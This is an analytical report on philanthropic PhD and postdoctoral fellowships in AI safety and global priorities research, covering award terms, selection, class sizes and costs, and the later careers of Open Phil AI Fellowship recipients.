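# PhD and Early-Career Fellowships for Longtermist Academic Research: What They Paid For and Where Their Recipients Went

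## What are these fellowships, and what were they meant to achieve?

From 2018, a small number of donors and charities paid graduate students and recent PhDs to study risks from artificial intelligence and the ethics and economics of the long-run future. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, supported five classes of PhD students in machine learning through the Open Phil AI Fellowship between 2018 and 2022. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, has named fellows since 2022, most of them under awards named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The sponsors in philosophy and economics were the Forethought Foundation, a charity project that began in 2018, and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which worked at the University of Oxford from 2018 until it closed in July 2025. Open Philanthropy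 also gave Forethought £278,488 to promote academic research on global priorities. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, according to a note on *The Century Fellowship*.

Much of this spending is motivated by longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument is that if humanity survives for many thousands of years, most of the people who will ever live have yet to be born. If their lives matter as much as ours, and we can act now to predictably change how those lives go, doing so may matter more than almost anything we could do for people alive today. Critics deny that we can predict effects over centuries, or that we owe much to people who may never exist. A fellow in machine learning need not be a longtermist, because a person can also fear an AI catastrophe purely for the sake of people alive today.

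Global priorities research is academic work, mostly in philosophy and economics, on how to do the most good with limited resources. The Global Priorities Institute's *14th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* also links this question to psychology. The field's subjects include longtermism, how to act on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, whether a philanthropist should give now or later, and how to weigh animal welfare. When the Global Priorities Institute opened, it considered many of these questions relatively neglected in universities.

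### How students normally pay for a PhD

Most PhD students in these fields receive tuition remission, a waiver of fees. Among people who finished a US doctorate in 2024, 85 percent of computer scientists had received it, according to *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* from NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics. The share was 92 percent in economics, according to its *Social sciences research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex and major field*, and 90 percent in philosophy and religious studies, according to its *Humanities research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex and major field*. Many students cover their living costs by working for the university, and the kind of work depends on the discipline.

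According to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, 58 percent of new doctorate recipients in computer science relied mainly on research assistantships or traineeships, 16 percent on teaching assistantships and 15 percent on fellowships and similar grants. Research assistants are typically paid from a professor's grant, and the grant's topic tends to become their own. In the social sciences, which include economics, 34 percent relied mainly on teaching and 32 percent on fellowships. In the humanities, which include philosophy, 40 percent relied mainly on teaching, 37 percent on fellowships and only 2 percent on research assistantships.

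The benefits of an outside award vary by department. A computer scientist with a foundation's stipend no longer depends on a supervisor's grant, and can approach a professor who has no money for the topic or change direction halfway through. Economists and philosophers mainly gain time they would otherwise spend grading and leading classes. A competitive award also brings some prestige, which may help later with supervisors and hiring committees.

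This freedom has limits. A supervisor still has to agree to the project, and some departments require students to teach regardless of how they are funded. The funding also tends to run out before the student finishes. The median time from starting the programme to finishing the degree was 5.7 years in computer science, 5.8 in economics and 7.0 in philosophy and religious studies.

### What the awards paid

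Only the AI awards were large enough to replace departmental funding. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) describes a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research, and tuition and fees each year through the fifth year of the PhD. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* offered the same stipend and research money and five years of tuition, with a possible extension. Its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* paid $80,000 a year. The institute's later *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* offered the PhD terms to students researching how the two countries might reduce the risks of competing over AI.

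Fellowships in philosophy and economics paid much less. The Forethought Foundation first advertised its *Global Priorities Fellowship* with five places, starting in September 2019. By 2022 the stipend was £5,000 for a year, renewable for a second, according to a joint call from Forethought and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). That could help pay for travel or a summer without other work, but it would not replace a year's teaching income. The larger benefit was probably time in Oxford. GPI's Early Career Conference Programme brought PhD students and junior academics there for four weeks, each with a supervisor and a project to present at the end. The two schemes merged in 2023. GPI ran no fellowship in 2024 but announced one for summer 2025.

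| Programme | Run by | Years | Field | Stage | Amount | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | Open Philanthropy | Classes of 2018 to 2022 | AI and machine learning | PhD | $40,000 a year, $10,000 a year for research, tuition and fees | No class on the grant list after 2022 |
| Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship | Future of Life Institute | Classes of 2022 to 2025 | AI existential safety | PhD | $40,000 a year, $10,000 research fund, tuition and fees | Paused; no applications in autumn 2026 |
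| Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship | Future of Life Institute | Classes of 2022 to 2024 | AI existential safety | Postdoc | $80,000 a year, $10,000 research fund | Paused; no applications in autumn 2026 |
| US-China AI Governance Fellowship | Future of Life Institute | Classes of 2025 and 2026 | AI governance | PhD | As for the Buterin PhD award | Paused; no applications in autumn 2026 |
| Global Priorities Fellowship | Forethought Foundation | 2019 to 2022 | Philosophy, economics | Master's, PhD, early postdoc | £5,000 a year; no stipend for postdocs | Became part of the Oxford fellowship in 2023 |
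| Early Career Conference Programme | Global Priorities Institute | 2019 or earlier to 2022 | Philosophy, economics | PhD to early faculty | Four weeks in Oxford, with travel and lodging | Became part of the Oxford fellowship in 2023 |
| Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship | Global Priorities Institute | 2023; none in 2024; GPI announced a 2025 edition | Philosophy, economics, a little psychology | Master's to early faculty | £5,000 (usually not for postdocs) and four weeks in Oxford | Host institute closed in July 2025 |

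### From award to academic field

The hope behind such awards was that they would draw someone into a PhD, or free someone already doing one, to work on a question the discipline neglects. That person would become a professor or a recognised specialist and train others, until research on the question no longer needed a sponsor. The sponsors stated parts of this themselves. GPI wanted other academics to take up its questions, and in its 2022 call it sought people who might move into related academic research in the longer term. The Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* credits past fellows with strengthening the "global talent pipeline".

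The money matters only if the student would have done something else without it, such as taking a job, joining a different laboratory or writing a different thesis. FLI aimed its PhD award at people who planned to work on AI existential safety, and at existing students only if they would otherwise lack funding for that work. It also refunded shortlisted applicants' fees for up to five PhD programmes, which helps people who are still deciding whether to apply. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal 2021), by contrast, invited students who already had funding to apply if the mission and the community appealed to them. The award cannot have made the PhD possible for those students, so any effect it had on them came through freedom, community or prestige.

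Next, the student has to work on the neglected question and make progress. That requires a supervisor who can judge the work, journals or conferences that will publish it, and a question on which academic progress is of some use. The funders had in mind topics that are neglected because nobody has noticed them. If a topic is neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it, a stipend will not help much.

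Staying in academia also depends on finding a job there. US universities awarded 631 doctorates in philosophy and religious studies in 2024, and a new philosopher competes with that year's graduates and with earlier ones who are still looking. Computer scientists, by contrast, are in demand at companies that pay far more than universities do. A count of people who left academia would not distinguish a philosopher who couldn't find a post from a computer scientist who took a better-paid one elsewhere.

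Finally, the new professor has to keep working on the topic after the award ends, attract students to it and find money for them. If that money comes from the same few donors, the field still depends on them.

For illustration, if half of the fellows who reached each of the four steps succeeded at it, one award in sixteen would produce a professor who trains others in the neglected question. That might still be worthwhile, because a professor can supervise a dozen or more doctorates in a career. But the results of a programme with a few dozen fellows could depend on two or three people, and would therefore depend considerably on luck.

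### What each funder asked for

The funders did not all want the same thing from their fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, in its entry for the first class, gives fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which research is most valuable and act on their conclusions. It describes a small group with "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence", and plans for gatherings once or twice a year. Open Philanthropy selected fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale impacts a central focus of their research. Its suggested topics centred on AI alignment, the problem of building systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended, but it encouraged applications on other topics. Nothing in the mandate required fellows to become professors, so a fellow who took a company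 job after concluding that it would do more good had done what the funder asked.

FLI required applicants' work to fit its own definition of AI existential safety research. The definition covers analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and of what research would reduce that risk. It also covers technical work that could, if it succeeds, help bring the risk down to extremely low levels. An existential catastrophe is one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, as extinction would. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of AI models, qualifies only to the extent that it helps show whether a system's future behaviour could be catastrophic. Work that makes AI more competent in general, or that addresses lesser harms such as car crashes, does not automatically qualify, but can if it is part of a coherent plan for reducing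 existential risk.

The two approaches could be far apart. Noam Brown, a member of Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows, applied game theory to strategic reasoning with imperfect information. His research produced Libratus, the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker. Poker is a partially observable environment, and FLI lists creating agents that can optimise objectives in such environments as an example of work that does not automatically count. Brown might have argued that his research met FLI's definition, but Open Philanthropy did not require him to do so.

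Forethought wanted work that defended or criticised the idea that our effects on the very long-term future should come first. The Global Priorities Institute likewise sought arguments for and against longtermism for its *12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*. A fellow who published a strong refutation would have been a success by that standard, even though the donors presumably hoped longtermism was true.

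### Counting who stayed

The programmes' aims differ too much for one measure of success to fit them all, but two tests of what former fellows do now make their careers comparable. A former fellow counts as having stayed in academia if they hold a research or teaching post at a university or public research institute. Their work counts as risk-relevant, in any sector, if its stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk or to study the long-run future.

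A safety researcher at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI) counts as having left academia because their employer is a company, even though they may publish at the same conferences as before and mentor PhD students. Their work counts as risk-relevant because of its stated aim. FLI would dispute giving credit for this work, since it regards a move from its fellowship to such a company, even to a safety team, as a net negative for humanity.

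The other test, whether someone does risk-relevant work, is harder to apply to a professor of general machine learning. A professor who develops faster training methods has stayed in academia but does not do risk-relevant work, even if the methods later help others to make AI safer. Stated aims are a crude guide because they favour people who describe their research in the right vocabulary, and a short biography often doesn't make the aims clear. Felix Berkenkamp, also in the 2018 class, worked on theoretical safety guarantees for robots that learn, which could be a step towards controlling very powerful systems or just a way to prevent damage to robots. But indirect benefits are even harder to trace, and people could claim them for nearly any research.

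Career pressures can lead a fellow to pass one of the two tests, staying in academia and staying on the topic, but fail the other. In machine learning, labs hire people specifically to work on safety and offer them computing power that few universities can match, so a fellow may leave academia to stay on the topic. In philosophy and economics, a young academic may keep the post but drift towards topics that hiring committees and journals already recognise. For the awards to build a field, some fellows must pass both tests. Even that would not show that the awards made the difference, because the funders chose people who were already interested.

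Current students should be counted separately. The 2022 Open Phil class included Adam Gleave, then in the fifth year of a PhD, and Erik Jenner, who had yet to begin one. At the median pace for computer science, a student who started in autumn 2022 would finish in 2028. In a hypothetical group of ten fellows, with three professors, three people in industry and four current students, the share in academia would be 70 percent if students count as academics, 30 percent if they count as leavers, and 50 percent among those who have finished. Only the last figure measures where people go after the PhD, and for recent classes it is based on very few people.

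Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists five fellows in the 2022 class whose funding it split equally with FLI: Jenner, Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Zhijing Jin and Johannes Treutlein. All five also appear on FLI's roster, so adding the two lists would count them twice.

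## How did the Open Phil AI Fellowship choose and pay its students?

A student who won the Open Phil AI Fellowship before starting a PhD could expect $250,000 over five years, with $200,000 for living costs and $50,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs. Open Philanthropy also paid tuition and fees. Students who joined later got less in total because support ended after the fifth year of the PhD. According to Open Philanthropy's programme page, *AI Fellowship*, support could be renewed beyond that point, and students already in their fifth year could apply for one year of support at a time.

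The money came with few conditions. Fellows could intern wherever they liked, and Open Philanthropy placed no intellectual property restrictions on their research. They could change topics within AI, take the funding to another research group or university, or defer it, as Cassidy Laidlaw of the 2022 class did until 2023. If a fellow wanted to do research outside academia, Open Philanthropy said it would do its best to keep supporting the work. These terms let a student who had fallen out with a supervisor move to another group, and put no pressure on anyone to stay in a university.

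Open Philanthropy wanted the fellows to know one another, too. When it announced each of the first four classes, it described plans for regular gatherings, where fellows could also meet other researchers with similar interests. When it announced the 2022 class, it still spoke of fostering a community but no longer mentioned gatherings.

### How Open Philanthropy picked them

Daniel Dewey investigated the grants for the classes of 2018 to 2021, jointly with Catherine Olsson in 2020. Asya Bergal put out the call for applications for the last class. Bergal, her colleague Nick Beckstead and a few outside machine learning researchers read applicants' research statements. Open Philanthropy told applicants that Bergal and Beckstead knew the broad outlines of the field but were not experts in any particular discipline, so they presumably relied heavily on the outside readers and letters of recommendation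 to judge technical strength.

Applicants sent a two-page statement, a curriculum vitae and up to three letters of recommendation. There were four selection criteria: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in AI's long-term impacts. The first two are fairly easy to judge from a publication record and a professor's letter, but the statement mattered most for the other two. An applicant could satisfy the readers by proposing research that Open Philanthropy already thought valuable, or by reasoning carefully about how some other line of research was relevant to the risks from AI. Open Philanthropy explained that a student's motivations and reasoning can be more indicative than their immediate plans.

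That is a sensible way to judge people at the start of a PhD, who often change topics, but a clever applicant can prepare for it. A student working on faster training methods had good reason to write two thoughtful pages about catastrophic risk if those pages might bring in $250,000, and the readers had few ways to tell a lasting interest from a temporary one.

Open Philanthropy's stated aim narrowed over time. In its October 2020 call, as relayed by UCSB GradPost, it invited applications on "any research topic within AI" from students interested in good outcomes from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did. In the final version of the programme page, it wanted research that makes advanced AI less likely to pose a global catastrophic risk, and applicants had to explain the connection. That version mentions Anthropic,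 which began in 2021, so the new wording may have applied when Open Philanthropy chose the 2022 class. But in Open Philanthropy's October 2021 call, Bergal still used the older, looser phrase about AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts".

### Class sizes and costs

Open Philanthropy lists grants totaling about $8.7 million for the five classes. The amounts are estimates from the time of the award, because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain. Where Open Philanthropy reported "more than" some number of applicants, the acceptance rate below is an upper limit.

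| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Amount | Amount per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | 2.6% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 or 5 | 397 | 1.0% or 1.3% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 or $200,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not stated | Unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
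| All | 40 or 41 | | | $8,710,000 | $218,000 or $212,000 |

Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020. The class of 2021 had the most applicants on record but was the smallest of the five. Over the first four classes, Open Philanthropy accepted fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Its programme page gives a best guess of three to eight awards a year, but the classes of 2020 and 2022 were larger than that.

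The cost per fellow depends mostly on how many years of the PhD remained and what the university charged. Stipend and research money alone came to $50,000 a year, so the 2018 figure of $178,000 per fellow would cover about three and a half years even if tuition were free. Several of the first fellows must therefore have been well into their degrees. Only 14 of the 41 biographies that Open Philanthropy published give the student's stage: six had yet to start, three were in their first year, four in their second, and Adam Gleave was in the fifth.

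Gleave's case shows that an award could change little for someone close to finishing a PhD. Before the 2022 award, Gleave had shown that an AI player can make its opponent fail by behaving seemingly at random. The fellowship did not contribute to that result, although it may have helped with later work.

The 2022 figure is probably low for a different reason. FLI paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellowships. If the $1,840,000 covers only Open Philanthropy's share, it paid for the equivalent of 8.5 fellowships at about $216,000 each, close to the average of $229,000 for the four earlier classes.

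Most of the money went to students at a few universities. Of the 41 fellows, twelve were at Berkeley, eleven at Stanford, and four each at MIT and Oxford. Many already had impressive records. Before Open Philanthropy announced the 2019 class, Chris Maddison and Noam Brown from the first class and Lydia T. Liu and Max Simchowitz from the second had won or shared best-paper awards at leading machine learning conferences. Liu also already had a fellowship from Microsoft. Such students tend to do well whoever pays for their PhD, so a list of distinguished former fellows would be weak evidence that the fellowship caused their success.

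### The fifth fellow of 2021

For 2021, Open Philanthropy reports about $1,000,000 for four fellows but gives biographies of five: Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan and Tan Zhi-Xuan. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, says Open Philanthropy recommended $1,300,000 for five fellows in the same grant.

A revised tuition estimate could explain the difference in money but not the difference in the number of fellows. The two records of the 2018 grant also give different amounts, $1,135,000 in the Good Ventures version and $1,245,000 in Open Philanthropy's, but both give the number of fellows as seven. The $300,000 gap in 2021 is about what five years at an expensive American university would cost for one student. The simplest explanation is that one of the five fellows declined the award or gave it up early, and that Open Philanthropy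 corrected the total and the headcount but left the biography in place. An editing mistake is also possible. Neither organisation explains the difference, and neither record indicates which fellow it would have been.

The uncertainty has little effect on the overall cost, but it affects any count of careers, because someone who never took the money should not count as a success or a failure of the fellowship. The figures below include all five because Open Philanthropy listed them as members of the class.

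### What the fellows were working on when chosen

Open Philanthropy's sample topics suggest what it hoped to see. Many fell under reward learning, reliability or interpretability. Reward learning means teaching a system a complicated goal from human behaviour or feedback, because a simple score written in advance may leave out much of what people want. Reliability, often called robustness, means that a system keeps working on inputs unlike its training data, including inputs designed to fool it. Interpretability research might reveal why a system makes a decision before that decision does harm. Open Philanthropy warned that not all work on its reward learning and reliability topics would be relevant to alignment.

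The table below groups the fellows by the interests stated in their biographies. A fellow counts under alignment or safety only if the biography describes the goal as making AI systems safe or aligning them with human values or intentions. Fellows whose main stated aim was robustness, reliability, interpretability or fairness form the middle group. Everyone else counts as general machine learning.

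| Class | Alignment or safety by name | Robustness, interpretability or fairness | General machine learning | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 2020 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| All | 10 | 16 | 15 | 41 |

In the first four classes, 3 of 30 fellows (Smitha Milli, Dan Hendrycks and Collin Burns) described their work as alignment or safety, compared with 7 of 11 in 2022. The early classes were mostly very strong machine learning students with a wide range of interests. Aidan Gomez, for example, was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, and Cody Coleman wanted to cut the cost of producing the best models. Such research could plausibly speed up the arrival of the systems that worried Open Philanthropy.

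Some of these decisions could have gone the other way. Felix Berkenkamp wanted robots to learn safely, and Siddharth Karamcheti wanted agents to act safely in different environments. Both are in the middle group because their biographies are more about how a machine behaves in its surroundings than about controlling very capable AI. Leqi Liu and Tan Zhi-Xuan studied how to infer people's preferences or goals, which is close to reward learning, but neither biography mentions alignment. Ethan Perez, a 2020 fellow, was trying to build systems that could answer questions people cannot. That is near the centre of the alignment problem as Open Philanthropy described it, because human feedback is of limited use when no human knows the right answer. Gleave worked on robustness, with particular emphasis on learning human values.

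Moving all six of these people into the first column gives 8 of 30 before 2022 and 8 of 11 in 2022. The shift remains but looks less abrupt.

FLI's involvement accounts for much of the change. All five of the fellows it jointly funded are in the first column, as expected, since FLI reserved its Buterin fellowships for work on AI existential safety. Of the six fellows Open Philanthropy funded alone in 2022, two named alignment as their interest, Laidlaw and Lauro Langosco. That is a higher share than before, but it is only two people. Fashion may also have contributed, because "alignment" was a more familiar word among machine learning students in 2022 than in 2018, and some of the earlier fellows might have used it had they written their biographies four years later.

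A fellow's biography is a poor substitute for the application statement that the readers judged. Maddison's biography concerns tools for inference and optimisation, but Open Philanthropy presumably chose Maddison in 2018 because the application contained good reasons to think that Maddison cared about where AI was heading. By 2020 Maddison was helping to supervise another fellow, Dami Choi, at the University of Toronto. The field-builders hoped that one fellow would help train the next in this way, but Choi's biography is about making neural network training faster, more reliable and more interpretable, and does not mention catastrophic risk.

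### Why it stopped

Open Philanthropy made no awards after the 2022 class. Its programme page states that the fellowship "is on pause until further notice" and gives no reason. The calls for the 2021 and 2022 classes each went out the previous October, so the lack of a 2023 class suggests the pause had begun by autumn 2022.

Alexander Berger reported in Open Philanthropy's annual review, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, that the organisation's available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022. Yet it recommended more than $650 million in grants that year, up from about $400 million the year before, and significantly expanded its longtermist grantmaking. The last class of fellows cost less than 0.3 percent of the 2022 total. A shortage of funds may have prompted a review of the programme, but Open Philanthropy could very likely still afford it.

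A more likely explanation, though still a guess, is that other programmes had made the fellowship less necessary. Berger does not mention the fellowship among the year's longtermist open calls, which had led to grants for scholarships, university courses and alignment projects, among other things. Open Philanthropy was already considering every fellowship applicant for its separate early-career programme. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding*, which describes that programme under its later name, gives the example of a final-year undergraduate who wants to do a master's or PhD in machine learning to help reduce risks from AI. So a student could still ask the same funder to pay for a doctorate, but would no longer join a small, named class and would probably gain less prestige with hiring committees.

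Academics could also apply to Open Philanthropy for project grants. Its call for work on aligning deep learning systems was open to anyone and invited proposals for up to $1 million over two years. One grant of that size would cost as much as four or five fellowships. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced a call for technical safety research. It expected to spend roughly $40 million on this in five months, more than four times what it committed to all five classes of fellows. The call covered requests ranging from small sums for access to AI models to funding for new research organisations.

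A professor can use a project grant to employ PhD students, who work on AI safety from the first day, unlike most fellows. But these students depend on the professor for both their income and their topic, and they lose the funding if they leave the group.

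## Where did the Open Phil AI fellows go?

Of the 41 fellows, 11 have a known later post, and six of those work at universities. Between one and three of the 11 do risk-relevant work, depending on how generously one reads their stated aims, and only one or two do such work at a university. The later posts of the other 30 are unknown, so the figures for the whole fellowship could be very different.

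Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a follow-up of its fellows, so tracing their careers means searching university, employer and personal pages, many of which are undated. The 30 gaps reflect an incomplete search. Most of these fellows very probably have public pages too, and a few are prominent.

The table below gives the latest known position of each traced fellow. "Doubtful" marks work that might well reduce catastrophic risk but does not have that as a stated aim.

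| Fellow | Class | Latest known post | Sector | Date of evidence | Risk-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | University | February 2026 | Doubtful |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Assistant professor, Toronto (on leave) | University | Undated, 2025 or later | No |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | Postdoc, UC San Francisco | University | November 2025 | No |
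| Ruth Fong | 2018 | Lecturer, Princeton | University | Undated; joined in 2021 | No |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | Researcher, OpenAI | Frontier lab | November 2026 | No |
| Michael Janner | 2018 | Researcher, OpenAI | Frontier lab | Undated; newest paper 2023 | No |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | Research scientist, Bosch | Other company | Undated, probably old | No |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Chief executive, Cohere | Other company | September 2026 | No |
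| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | Stein Fellow, Stanford; perhaps now assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | University | 2024; April 2026 | No |
| Dami Choi | 2020 | Member of technical staff, Transluce | Non-profit | Undated, 2025 or later | Doubtful |
| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | Assistant professor, Toronto | University | 2026 | Yes |

The untraced fellows are:

| Class | Untraced |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Julius Adebayo, Pratyusha Kalluri, Siddharth Karamcheti, Lydia T. Liu, Smitha Milli, Max Simchowitz |
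| 2020 | Cody Coleman, Frances Ding, Stanislav Fort, Peter Henderson, Dan Hendrycks, Leqi Liu, Clare Lyle, Ethan Perez, Alex Tamkin |
| 2021 | Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Meena Jagadeesan, Jesse Mu, Tan Zhi-Xuan |
| 2022 | Maksym Andriushchenko, Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Adam Gleave, Qian Huang, Erik Jenner, Daniel Kunin, Cassidy Laidlaw, Lauro Langosco, Johannes Treutlein |

### The academics

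Raghunathan's career is close to what a field-builder would hope for. Raghunathan finished a PhD at Stanford in 2021, did a postdoc at Berkeley, and then joined the computer science faculty at Carnegie Mellon. The university's *Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows* lists Raghunathan among that year's 126 winners of a prize for early-career scholars. Open Philanthropy was still paying for some of the work several years after the fellowship began. According to the ICLR conference biography *Aditi Raghunathan*, the other sponsors of Raghunathan's group were Apple, Google and Schmidt Futures, so the group did not depend on donors worried about catastrophe.

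Aditi Raghunathan is a doubtful case of a fellow doing risk-relevant work, because neither of two biographies mentions catastrophe. Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* describes an interest in robust systems with guarantees for trustworthy use in the real world. TWIML AI's *Aditi Raghunathan* describes an interest in finding the root causes of frontier models' failures and improving the models' "reliability and safety". The second description sounds more risk-relevant, but it would fit someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving bad medical advice as well as someone worried about AI catastrophe.

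Zhijing Jin is the only traced fellow whose work clearly counts. The Future of Life Institute, which paid half the cost of Jin's award, now lists Jin as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and credits Jin's lab with 11 papers on AI safety. Some test how easily fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can weaken its safeguards. Others study whether groups of AI agents cooperate over a shared resource, whether models lean towards democratic or authoritarian politics, and when they endorse limits on human rights. The work meets a test of stated aims because Jin accepted an award reserved for AI existential safety and the lab presents its papers as safety research, though a strict reader might object that several concern social harms and not extinction.

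Chris Maddison, also at Toronto, is a professor who trains others but does not work on risk. His page, *Chris J. Maddison*, describes research on how capabilities emerge as AI models train on large, varied datasets, and a plan to build foundational AI systems for medicine and biology. It lists six former PhD students and three former postdocs, none of whom is now at a university. Six are at companies, including Microsoft, Huawei and the start-up Thinking Machines, and one is at Eurecat, a technology centre in Spain. The other two, Dami Choi and Daniel Johnson, are at Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

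Choi, the 2020 fellow whom Maddison helped to supervise, therefore works close to AI safety. It is hard to give Maddison or the fellowship much credit for this, because Choi had a second supervisor, David Duvenaud, and was already interested in interpretability at the time of the award. Still, a professor's students can end up nearer to the sponsor's concerns than the professor, and a count of fellows' own jobs doesn't show this. It also doesn't show that a fellow can stay in academia while all nine of the researchers they train leave, as Maddison's list illustrates.

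Maddison's place in the university column is somewhat uncertain. An older biography, University of Toronto's *Chris J. Maddison*, lists a research post at DeepMind alongside the professorship, and the University of Toronto directory marks Maddison as on leave. Machine learning professors often spend their leave at companies, but they also take leave for many other reasons.

Ruth Fong and Jon Gauthier stayed in academia, in jobs less likely to build a field. According to Princeton University's *Ruth Fong*, Fong joined as teaching faculty in 2021, teaches introductory courses, and researches how to explain AI models and design more interpretable ones. This research is very close to what Fong was doing in 2018. Lecturers may influence hundreds of undergraduates, but they usually supervise few PhD students.

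Gauthier is a postdoc who builds computational models of how people understand and produce language, and uses them to explain brain activity. When the fellowship began, Gauthier expected it to support more interpretable and robust language systems, and discussion of AI's short- and long-term risks. The later publications are mostly about speech, grammar and the brain. Gauthier was already doing a PhD in cognitive science at the time of the award, so this was only a small change of direction, but the work is fairly different from what Open Philanthropy had in mind. The postdoc began in September 2023, so Gauthier may well have left it by now.

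Andrew Ilyas probably works at a university, though his exact job is uncertain. Stanford University's *A new Stein Fellow for 2024* announced his fellowship there, starting that autumn. Wikipedia's *Draft:Andrew Ilyas*, a poor source that an editor rejected in April 2026, lists a later post as assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon. Ilyas wants to make machine learning predictable and reliable, which resembles Raghunathan's aim, but neither source connects his research to the dangers of frontier models.

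### The people who went to companies

Noam Brown works at OpenAI on making models more capable. Brown (2025) lists multi-step reasoning, multi-agent AI and self-play as specialities. In self-play, a system improves by competing against copies of itself. In an earlier job at Meta, Brown co-developed CICERO, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Brown seems to have carried ideas from the PhD into some of the most important capability research of the following years. In the Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) explained that AI progress had come mainly from using more data and computing power in training, while a simple ChatGPT query cost less than a cent. Reasoning models also use more computing power when answering. Brown then described how research labs had competed for years at poker by building ever larger bots. In 2015, Brown's team at Carnegie Mellon challenged four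 top professionals to 80,000 hands. Its bot Claudico lost, but the later bot, Libratus, won.

Brown does take an interest in alignment. Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026) covers how people will know whether models are aligned before AI starts to improve itself. But discussing a risk doesn't make reducing it the main aim of someone's work, so Brown counts as a no. Brown also has little attachment to the kind of career that PhD fellowships support. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* (November 2026), Brown advises promising students to join AI labs before they finish their degrees.

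Michael Janner also went to OpenAI. On his page, *Michael Janner*, he describes work on language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. The page is probably a few years old, so he could have changed jobs or projects since.

In 2019, the year of the award, Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models and software to businesses and governments. Cohere announced in September 2026 that it had signed a merger agreement with the German company Aleph Alpha (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The deal needs regulators' approval. In October, Cohere proposed to buy AISLE, which builds systems that find and fix unknown flaws in critical software. Stanislav Fort of the 2020 class may have co-founded AISLE, but that is unconfirmed, so Fort remains among the untraced fellows.

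Gomez counts under other companies, not frontier labs, because Cohere's models are not among the most capable. This is arguable, since Cohere trains its own large models and presents the Aleph Alpha merger as a way to rival OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026, Gomez argued that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be left in charge of making AI safe, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). That may be sincere, but it is also convenient for the head of a Canadian competitor. Either way, running Cohere is not risk-relevant work unless one thinks that spreading AI development across more companies and countries makes a catastrophe less likely.

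Felix Berkenkamp's interests changed least. Bosch's staff page, *Felix Berkenkamp*, lists safe exploration among them, which means letting a machine learn by trial and error without breaking safety limits. Berkenkamp studied the same problem while a fellow. If Berkenkamp still works at Bosch, this is an example of a fellow continuing the same technical work without any stated concern about catastrophe.

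### How many stayed, and how many work on risk

The counts by class are below. No fellow is confirmed to have a government job or to be a current student, although some of the untraced fellows are surely students.

| Class | Fellows | University | Non-profit | Frontier lab | Other company | Untraced | Risk-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 2019 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
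| 2020 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 to 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Unknown |
| 2022 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 41 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 1 to 3 |

A strict count of academics would be three, leaving out Maddison (who is on leave), Fong (whose page is undated), and Ilyas (whose latest post is sourced to a rejected encyclopedia draft). But every untraced fellow could also have stayed in academia.

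| Out of 41 fellows | Lower bound | Doubtful cases included | Every untraced fellow included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in academia | 3 | 6 | 36 |
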